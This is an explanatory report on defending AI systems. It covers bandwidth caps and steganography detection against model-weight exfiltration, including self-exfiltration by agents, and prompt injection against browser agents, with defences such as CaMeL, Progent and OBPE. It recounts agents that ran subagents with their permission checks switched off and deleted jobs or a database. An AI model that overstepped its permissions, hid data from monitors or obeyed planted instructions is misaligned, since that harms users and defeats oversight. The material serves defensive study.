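At one megabyte per second, copying the weights out takes about eleven and a half days, while copying the customer table takes less than a minute. To make the table take as long as the weights, an administrator would have to cap traffic at 50 bytes per second, and a two-megabyte web page would then take 11 hours to load.

Slowing a theft helps only if someone stops it before it finishes. If a security team needs three days to notice and block a transfer, the cap for a one-terabyte file has to be below about 3.9 megabytes per second. The cap has to be lower still if the thief can compress the file first, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that weights can be compressed.

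A cap sized for model weights does not protect valuable secrets that take up little data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

The cap also does little to stop distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. In a joint advisory from September 2026, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models. At roughly four bytes per token, five billion tokens come to 20 gigabytes, or 2% of a one-terabyte file, and they leave the servers as replies to apparent customers. According to the blogger's account of the August report, Anthropic expects that making distillation harder will make stealing weights more attractive.

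### Covering every exit

The cap has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits. Ten exits that each allow one megabyte per second would let a terabyte out together in 28 hours.

Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly, so the weights could also leave from those companies' servers. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic had therefore probably broken its promise to resist corporate spies at those companies. Whether it did depends on how well the hosts guard the weights, which the public can't see. But the first point applies to the cap, because a limit on Anthropic's own network can't slow a copy leaving from another company's.

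Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples it gives include access approvals, audit logs and penetration tests, but not bandwidth limits. The list is not complete, so some partners may well have a cap. By August, Anthropic was warning that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven.

Anthropic also has legitimate reasons to move weights. Sending a new model to another data centre means transferring terabytes, so there are presumably approved exceptions to the cap, and each needs some other protection. Anthropic already has one such protection, a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. In 2025 it listed reducing the "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work.

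### Noticing in time

An incident in April 2026 gives some idea of how long detection can take. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to several models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The comparison is loose because the contractors did not get any weights, and a large transfer should set off alarms that a misused key does not. Still, at one megabyte per second, 1.2 terabytes could leave in two weeks. Better alarms have to shorten the time before Anthropic learns of a problem, which accounted for almost all of the delay in this case.

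Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents has also had gaps. The August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the subagents, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The gap was in monitoring agents rather than network traffic, but a bandwidth alarm that does not cover the whole network has the same weakness.

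A cap slows an agent that copies model weights off the servers just as much as it slows a human thief. Anthropic considers that case, which it calls self-exfiltration, in its February risk report. Someone who can alter the cap or switch off the alarms is harder to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. They are also not designed to stop states that target the company with new attack methods.

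*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection. The first is enough to stop amateurs, and the fifth is meant to stop a state that has made the company a top target. In *Security*, an undated talk, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing the second level and moving into the third. Anthropic's policy recommends roughly the fourth level for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

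A rate cap is too weak for the fifth level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers built only to run finished models, with strictly separated systems and links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Their connectivity is limited and their software is fixed, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

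Anthropic described its cap from the start as a step towards isolated networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) had run workloads in prototype environments, mainly to measure the loss of productivity, and planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less work into the physical security that such environments also need.

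### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

The cap must leave room for the answers that a model's servers have to send out. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposes comparing the size of the model's weights with the total data its servers will have to send over the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, a company could cap uploads at the total and make it impossible to steal the weights, even for someone who fully controlled the servers.

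Text takes up little space, so even a busy service can stay under a low cap. A service that sends a million answers a day, each 2,000 characters long, sends 2 gigabytes a day. That averages about 0.02 megabytes per second, well under a cap of one megabyte per second. A service that sends 100 million such answers a day averages 2.3 megabytes per second and needs a higher cap. It sends one terabyte of text in five days.

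A popular service therefore probably can't rely on a lifetime total. A thief who controls the server might also hide the weights inside answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. The traffic would then stay under the cap and go to ordinary customers. Greenblatt also suggested compressing the answers so that the servers need to send less data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* adds that a company can separate the machines that hold the weights from those that assemble images and text for users. The cap on the machines holding the weights then has to allow only for the model's own output.

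Another defence is to check the model's answers for hidden data. A model produces text by a known procedure, so hiding data in an answer means choosing some words differently from how the model would have chosen them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a trusted machine with the same model compare answers with what the procedure should have produced and flag those that deviate too far. The check has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different hardware. This leaves a little room for hidden data, and the paper derives limits on how much could get through.

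Even an imperfect check for hidden data would make the cap far more effective. If it limited hidden data to 1% of the output, the service with 100 million daily answers would take 500 days to leak a terabyte instead of five. A thief working that slowly gives the defender a long series of answers to test, but repeated testing eventually produces false alarms by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with a statistical test that stays reliable however often the defender looks at the accumulating evidence.

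Anthropic has built a related prototype that runs on live traffic and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes its purpose as catching attackers who secretly modify a model, so the prototype is not evidence that the company can detect stolen weights in its output. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all of its internal model output, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault.

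### Alarms on a web server

A cap on outgoing data works less well for the web server with customer records, because the customer table is small compared with the server's normal traffic, whereas a model file is enormous compared with the answers a model server sends. With 10,000 visits a day at two megabytes each, the web server sends 20 gigabytes of pages and pictures a day, and the 50-megabyte table is a quarter of one percent of that. Traffic also varies with the number of visitors, so a tight cap would slow the shop down on its busiest days, and it would still let the table out in seconds.

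An alarm is less disruptive than a cap, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of the administrator's time and does not turn customers away. But an alarm on total traffic would miss a 50-megabyte upload of the table. The administrator should set a separate alarm for connections that the server opens itself, which normally send little data, so an upload of that size would stand out.

The agent makes that threshold harder to choose. If the harness runs on the server, it sends the model a longer prompt after every tool call. Two hundred calls with prompts averaging 400 kilobytes send 80 megabytes, more than the size of the customer table. The connection to the model's provider therefore needs its own, higher threshold, which could let a leak of the table through that connection go unnoticed.

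At one megabyte per second, a table this small will have left the server before the administrator opens the message from even a well-placed alarm. The company can still learn from the alarm that it may have customers to notify. Larger transfers leave more time to respond. A 500-gigabyte copy of the server's whole disk would take almost six days at that rate, so an administrator who checks the alarms every morning could stop it on the first or second day.

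## Chrome's agent and the websites it may read and act on

A browser agent can do serious damage without sending much data or contacting an unfamiliar address. It works in the user's own browser, which is often already signed in to an email account, a bank and several shops, and it clicks and types there much as the user would. If it forwards a private message or orders the wrong thing, the website receives an ordinary request from a signed-in customer. Google's version is auto browse, a feature of Chrome that runs on the company's Gemini models. In October 2026, paying subscribers in India could use it to fill in forms, compare pages and build grocery orders, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

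### One browser signed in to many sites

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, hostname and port number. The policy stops a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another, even if one is embedded in the other. For example, a malicious page can't read a bank account page open in another tab.

An agent can carry information across that boundary because it reads pages from several origins and then acts on them. One model receives the text of all those pages, so an instruction planted on one page can change what the agent does on another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

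Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or script the agent encounters could carry the planted text. OpenAI describes the attack as aimed at the agent, whereas older attacks deceived the user or exploited a flaw in the browser's code. A careful user with an up-to-date browser is therefore still vulnerable.

A sandbox around the browser would protect the other files on the computer, but not the user's email or bank account, which are on the web and which the browser has to reach. If the administrator of the web server has the hosting company's dashboard open in Chrome, an agent could delete the shop's site through it without touching a local file, and would connect only to an address that the firewall must allow. Google tells companies that this access is an advantage because the browser "holds the context of an employee's workday", but anyone who takes over the agent gets the same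 access.

### Buying a T-shirt

In December 2025, Google published *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which describes several layers of checks and illustrates them with an agent shopping for T-shirts. Suppose the user asks the agent to compare the price of a plain blue T-shirt at two shops and buy the cheaper one.

Chrome first determines which sites the task needs. The planning model, which chooses the agent's next step, proposes sites, and a separate gating function accepts or rejects each one. The gating function receives no web content, so text planted on a page can't directly influence its decision. The full design has two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable origins. In this example, the two shops would be read-writable and a site with T-shirt reviews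 would be read-only. The user's bank and email would be in neither set.

The agent then opens the first shop's page, which contains an advertisement from an unrelated origin. Chrome does not send the advertisement to the model. The rest of the page might still contain planted instructions, so Google uses a technique called spotlighting to make the model strongly prefer the user's instructions to text on the page. Google has also trained Gemini on known attacks. A classifier scans every page while the planning model works. If it detects text written to manipulate the agent, it blocks actions based on that text.

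Next, the agent tries to open the second shop's site. If the site is not in the readable set, another model checks that it is relevant before Chrome adds it and loads the page. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser to a new origin. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because an address can contain private data that the receiving server could record.

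When the agent proposes adding a shirt to the cart, the User Alignment Critic, a second model built with Gemini, compares that action with the user's goal. It should approve adding the shirt but veto a change to the account's recovery email. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and tries another plan. If the planning model keeps failing, the agent can return control to the user.

Buying the shirt may require signing in. Chrome asks the user before it signs in with Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored password. At the payment page, the agent is supposed to stop and either ask for permission or leave the last step to the user. It is also supposed to stop before sending messages. The agent also needs confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical records sites. The user can follow every step in a log and stop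 the task at any time.

Only some of these checks follow fixed rules. Chrome uses a list to identify sensitive sites and applies a set rule to addresses written by the model. Models judge whether an action serves the user's goal and whether a page contains an attack. The confirmation before a purchase also relies partly on models, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". The site sets combine both kinds of check. The gating function might wrongly admit a site, but Chrome can enforce the resulting list by withholding everything else.

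### A critic that never reads the page

The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, which keeps text planted on a web page from reaching it directly. Google drew partly on CaMeL, a research design that separates trusted from untrusted text. Anthropic similarly hides the results of tool calls from Claude Code's classifier.

The critic can't evaluate information it doesn't receive, however. Suppose a false review leads the planning model to rate one seller's T-shirt much higher than the others. Adding that shirt to the cart fits the user's request as well as adding any other, so the critic is unlikely to block it. The critic is better at catching actions unrelated to the task than bad choices within it.

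### What the site sets prevent

The sets of sites limit where a compromised agent could carry information. If the user is signed in to 30 sites and nothing restricts the agent, it could copy data from any of them to any of the other 29, which makes 870 routes. If the two shops are read-writable and the review site is read-only, it could copy data only from each shop to the other and from the review site to each shop. That leaves 4 routes, none of which involves the bank or the email account.

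Google launched with only part of the design, tracking just the read-writable set. Parker does not explain how this first version treated sites that the agent needed only to read. If Chrome put them in the same set, the agent could also click and type on them. If Chrome did not track them, it had no comparable limit on reading. Either way, Chrome lacked the separation that reduces the routes to 4.

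Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. They demonstrated a complete attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, in which a malicious page used the agent to obtain content from another origin. They found the conditions for such an attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, but did not demonstrate a complete one. The Chrome result is therefore evidence of what the agent could reach if a prompt injection succeeded, but little evidence of how often Google's critic or classifier would stop one. The missing read-only set may explain the result, though the test did not establish the cause.

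### Published attack rates

Google tests Chrome's agent against automatically generated malicious sites and uses the attack success rate to judge engineering changes, but Parker gives no figures. In a comparison from about June 2026, VentureBeat also found no published prompt-injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

The nearest substitute for a test of Chrome's agent is a Gray Swan benchmark, whose results Anthropic reported in September. It uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios involving coding, software tools and control of a computer's screen. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. The rates for most models from other companies were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested Gemini through its public interface, without Chrome's critic, site sets or confirmations, so the 9.2% doesn't measure how often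 attacks succeed against Chrome's agent.

Anthropic has published more about browsers. The same September report describes tests of the company's models on browser tasks in Claude Cowork, with 110 scenarios and 10 attempts at each. Every scenario ensured that the agent encountered the planted text, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success |
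|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Cowork always scans for planted instructions, so no customer runs it with the safeguards off. Auto mode adds the classifier that checks actions. An earlier test, run in July on a different set of 129 scenarios, is better evidence for the safeguards because attacks succeeded more often without them. Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.08% in auto mode.

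Opus 4.8 also accounts for 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1. When a request triggers certain safety classifiers, an older model answers in Fable 5.1's place. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and about 17% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. The requests that triggered a switch may have been harder to defend against, so the older model is not necessarily responsible for the whole gap. Still, a company that tests only its newest model could miss a weakness in the product.

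The zeros in the table have the same limitation as those in the Trajectory Labs test, because Anthropic also replayed attacks developed against Opus 4.7 without adapting them. Anthropic's coding tests show how much the success rate depends on the attacker. With the scan for planted instructions on, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1, while a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 12.80% on the same 40 scenarios. Neither test used auto mode's action classifier, so 12.80% is not an estimate for the browser product. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and its own system card covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

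OpenAI's figures are harder to apply to browsers because they cover indirect attacks, which can arrive through emails, uploaded files, code repositories and other tools as well as web pages. In August, the company reported average success rates of 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for these attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rates cannot be used to rank OpenAI's browser agent against Anthropic's, because each company chose its own attacks and test environments.

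### Bad choices on permitted sites

An attacker may not need to move the agent to another site. In November 2026, *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested four browser agents on shopping recommendations. Each agent read a review page that the researchers had altered to favour one listing. The planted text was either a plain instruction or something less direct, with 20 trials for each kind.

| Agent | Chose the attacker's listing, plain instruction | Chose it, less direct text |
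|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 20% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 0% | 60% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 0% | 20% |

With 20 trials, these percentages are rough, and the researchers did not test Chrome. But the low rates for plain instructions show that an agent can resist the obvious attack and still be easy to steer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had rated Edge and Brave among the browsers with stronger security properties because their agents had more limited access to pages. Limiting access helps prevent theft, but it doesn't ensure that an agent's recommendations are honest. Chrome's site sets have the same limitation, because the agent needs to read the review page.

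Trusted sites also publish text by people nobody has vetted. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to post a harmless comment on GitHub, the code-sharing site, under a problem report that contains an attacker's instructions. The agent can post only if GitHub is in the read-writable set, and the attacker's text comes from the same origin as the rest of the page.

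The shop on the web server could have this problem too. Its order pages might show customer records next to delivery notes written by customers, and let staff send messages to customers. An agent working there could follow instructions planted in a note and send one customer's address to another without leaving the site. The critic might veto the message as irrelevant to the task, and Chrome should ask for confirmation before the agent sends it. The site sets would not prevent this, because they only separate one site from another.

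A confirmation helps only if the user notices what is wrong, and the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment rarely did. Chrome's confirmations should be easier to judge, since a shopping task needs only a few and most people understand a payment better than a shell command. But a user who asked for a T-shirt and is shown one at a plausible price will probably approve it, even if a false review led the agent to that seller. Some products require less confirmation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet continues on its own once the user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations.

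Attackers can also use parts of the browser other than ordinary pages. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that malicious extensions, which are add-on programs for the browser, could manipulate the agents in Chrome and four other products. A site set is a poor defence against a program already inside the browser. Another route is WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools directly to agents. Chrome's developers have warned in their guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust, according to *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026).

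### Why Google accepted the remaining risk

Google does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Parker calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read untrusted pages, and says the layers are meant to make attacks difficult and costly. Restricting the agent more tightly would also make it less useful. An agent that could not work across sites, for example, would be of little use for comparing prices. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the same trade-off in browsers that give their agents only limited information about a page, which are safer but have agents that can do much less.

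Parker writes that Chrome started with the simpler version because it was hard to find the right balance for the site sets without seeing how they affected people's tasks. Google planned to adjust the sets over time. It also offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. Chrome updates itself, so a fix can reach users quickly.

These are reasonable arguments for releasing the agent with limits, but they work better for some harms than others. An update protects later users but can't recall a message or payment that has already gone out. Making attacks harder also helps less when one planted text can reach many agents. If 100,000 agents read the same false review and Chrome's checks together stop 99.9% of the resulting attacks, the attacker still succeeds 100 times with one review.

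Users can remove some of the risk by running the agent in a separate Chrome profile, which keeps its own sign-ins. If that profile is signed in only to the two shops, the agent has no access to a bank account or inbox that it could misuse. The web server's administrator could keep the hosting dashboard and the order pages in another profile and not use the agent there.

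## CaMeL and checking where data came from before it is sent

Chrome's site sets would not stop an agent from sending one customer's address to another customer through the shop's own site. To catch this, the software has to check where the address came from before the agent sends it. Information-flow tracking makes this possible by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing the label on to everything computed from it.

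CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) applies this idea to agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It is a research design that offers a stronger guarantee than the classifiers in Chrome and Claude Code, but agents built with it can do noticeably less.

### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which divides an agent's work between two models. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the design. This model never reads the emails, files or web pages that the plan will handle.

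An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no model in it, runs the plan line by line and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which has no tools. That model returns a value in a set format, and the interpreter stores it under a name without showing it to the planner.

Every value carries two labels, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. Each tool has a policy, a small function that checks a call's arguments and their labels, then returns "allow" or "deny". The interpreter runs the policy before it makes the call.

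In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name, fetches the document and sends it. If someone has planted text in the notes that makes the second model return a stranger's address, the program stays the same, but its last line sends the document to the stranger. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that his two-model design has this flaw.

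CaMeL's labels are meant to close that gap. The interpreter treats the address as untrusted because it came from the notes. Under the policy in Willison's explanation, an email goes out automatically only if the recipient is trusted. For an unknown address, the software can ask the user and hold the document until they answer.

This policy also interrupts legitimate requests, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes. The user has to approve the address unless it is already on a list of trusted addresses. A policy based on read permissions would allow the document to be sent to anyone who can already read it, so the user wouldn't have to approve Bob's address if he has that permission. Neither policy would detect a change to the document's name in the planted text that caused Bob to receive a different file he was allowed to see.

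### A report to the owner of the web server

The usual rule in information-flow tracking is that a value computed from two others has the sources of both, and that only people who may read both inputs may read the result. For a report based on a server log and a customer's order, this gives

Readers(report) = Readers(log) ∩ Readers(order).

An email may carry the report only if every recipient is in that set.

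Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to email an explanation of why an order page shows an error. The company has labelled the log as readable by the owner and the administrator, and customer records as readable by nobody outside the server.

| Line of the plan | Who may read the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the server's log | Owner and administrator | Allowed |
| Read the customer's order | Nobody outside the server | Allowed |
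| Have the model without tools write a report from both | Nobody outside the server | Allowed |
| Email the report to the owner | – | Refused |

The interpreter refuses at the last line of the plan, after working out the recipient and the report's labels but before calling the email tool. By then, the model without tools has already read the order. If the plan had used only the log, the owner would have been among the report's permitted readers and the email would have gone out.

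If a delivery note contained an instruction to email the order to a stranger, the attack would fail before the policy was checked, because the plan has no line that sends such an email and the model that reads the note cannot send one.

The owner may find the refusal absurd if the report says only that a postcode is missing. The interpreter tracks where the report came from but does not check whether it still contains anything private. The company therefore needs some way to release harmless results, though every exception removes some of the protection. A person could read the report and lift the label, for example. FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft, can let through answers that have only a few possible values, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information.

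CaMeL also helps limit the leak through the model's provider. Willison points out that the model that reads private text can be smaller than the planner and might run on the user's own machine. The planner's provider would then receive the owner's request but not the customer's order.

### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping the agent to a plan determined only by trusted information. Text that the agent reads can influence which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The planner never reads that text, so an attacker can't add a branch by trying many different wordings, a method that might work against a classifier.

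The second guarantee, about where data goes, depends on the quality of the policies and labels. If a policy lets anyone in the company receive customer records, the interpreter will allow that. Labels can also be wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar entry, whose description is trustworthy if the user wrote it and untrustworthy if an outsider did. A tool that labelled every description as the user's own would mark an outsider's text as trusted.

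CaMeL also assumes that the user means well. In Anthropic's February exercise, an employee pasted in a malicious prompt, and a CaMeL planner would have treated it as the employee's own request. A policy on the credentials could still have stopped the upload, and a label on customer records applies even to a dishonest employee, as long as she can't change the label. But CaMeL doesn't stop a user from requesting a harmful action that the policies allow, or a planner from making a bad plan on its own. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database even though nobody had planted any text.

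Another gap is the text that the agent shows to its user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents an alternative to CaMeL, describes a test in which an attacker planted a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted the reviews, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The paper argues that this was a scoring error because the policy permits showing public reviews to the user. That is fair, but a user who followed the recommendation would still be doing what the attacker wanted.

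CaMeL also has subtler leaks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show in *The LLMbda Calculus* that private information can affect which steps a plan takes, or whether a policy stops it, without CaMeL's labels recording the connection. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language that has a computer-checked proof of this kind. The agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks.

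The guarantee can also fail when one CaMeL agent delegates work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill et al., three agents had to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages, and that agent's planner treated the instructions as a trusted request. Text planted in the applicant database thus became part of the request, and the agent also sent the applicants' data to an outside address.

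Their repair sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repair, but agents using the repair completed somewhat fewer tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concluded that better arrangements of connected agents can recover only part of this lost usefulness.

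### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the numbers for these designs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as having money sent to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs each task with each goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 attack cases. The four settings together make 629. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent finished its task and whether the attacker's goal was met.

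*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the original tests. Two groups reran CaMeL in 2026 and got lower figures. One of them developed a rival system, *SecureClaw* (2026).

| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as reported by Tallam and Miller | 67% | – |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
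| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

The completion rates depend heavily on the set-up. *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. But the zero is expected from the design, and no rerun contradicts it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also found that in 22 of the 97 tasks, neither CaMeL nor their extension produced a plan that did what the user wanted. A better planner would probably fix many of these failures. It would help less with another 17 tasks, which were harmless but which both systems blocked for breaking a policy. Six of those 17 were banking tasks, out of 16 banking tasks in total. Garby and colleagues likewise found that turning on the policy checks halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes, so a completion rate measured with the checks off overstates how many tasks the design completes with them on.

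CaMeL's extra model calls cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with CaMeL running on GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL, because a planner can usually foresee the steps. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in shopping, code hosting and daily life, some of which depend on helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL completes none of the AgentDyn tasks, according to *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026). *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also found no completed tasks in these three settings and explains that the planner can't map the whole flow of data in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever is on Alice's to-do list, the planner can't plan the steps because it isn't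 allowed to read the list.

One way around this is to let the planner write further plans during the task. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* presents a system that does this and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. But the test assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so it doesn't measure the burden of asking for approval.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

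*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. It introduces a small language in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. On the web server, one rule might allow the restart tool only for the web service, and another might allow email only to the owner. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

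A model drafts the rules from the user's request before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since planted text might influence those proposals, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules with the new. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

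Any wider permission needs approval. For Alice's to-do list, the first policy allows only a search for her email. The list then requires reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack, so Progent requests approval to add those tools. An instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger would also require a new permission, which the user could refuse. Progent can therefore attempt tasks that CaMeL can't plan, provided somebody judges these requests well.

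With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. The researchers had set Progent to automatically approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depends mostly on how well the model drafts rules and little on the solver. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, which should help with approval fatigue. However, a reviewer in an experiment probably reads more carefully than an employee at work.

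*SecureClaw* reports a higher attack success rate for Progent, against which 24 of 629 attacks succeeded (3.8%). Progent completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison.

A Progent rule checks the arguments of a call but not where they came from. A rule that allows email to the owner also allows an email containing a customer record, unless the record matches a pattern the rule forbids. CaMeL would refuse to send that email because of the label on the record. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

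### A limit that the data's owner sets

CaMeL and Progent let the agent's software read private data, and check the data when the software tries to use it. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) also controls what a read returns. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda described it in August 2026 in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. All of the agent's requests to a service pass through a proxy, which holds the service's password and can refuse a request, narrow it, or remove records and fields from the reply.

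Two policies can apply to each request. The owner of the data writes one that sets the most any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent may write a second one for it, which can only remove permissions. If the shop's owner lets agents read order numbers and delivery dates, and a developer's policy for one agent lists order numbers and customers' addresses, that agent can read only order numbers. A careless or dishonest developer can't get access to the addresses by adding them to the agent's policy.

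The researchers tested OBPE on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They ran 3,621 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, including repeats and several variants of the set-up. The table gives combined results for the four models with no rules about data, with six written rules in the prompt, and with the same rules plus OBPE.

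| Outcome | No rules | Written rules | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task completed | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

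The written rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to keep protected data from reaching them. An agent that has a password in its prompt can still use it or send it somewhere, even if its final answer leaves it out. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages did no better, because it acted only after the agent had received the data. In trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, security failures occurred in 58.6% of cases with the reviewer and in none with OBPE.

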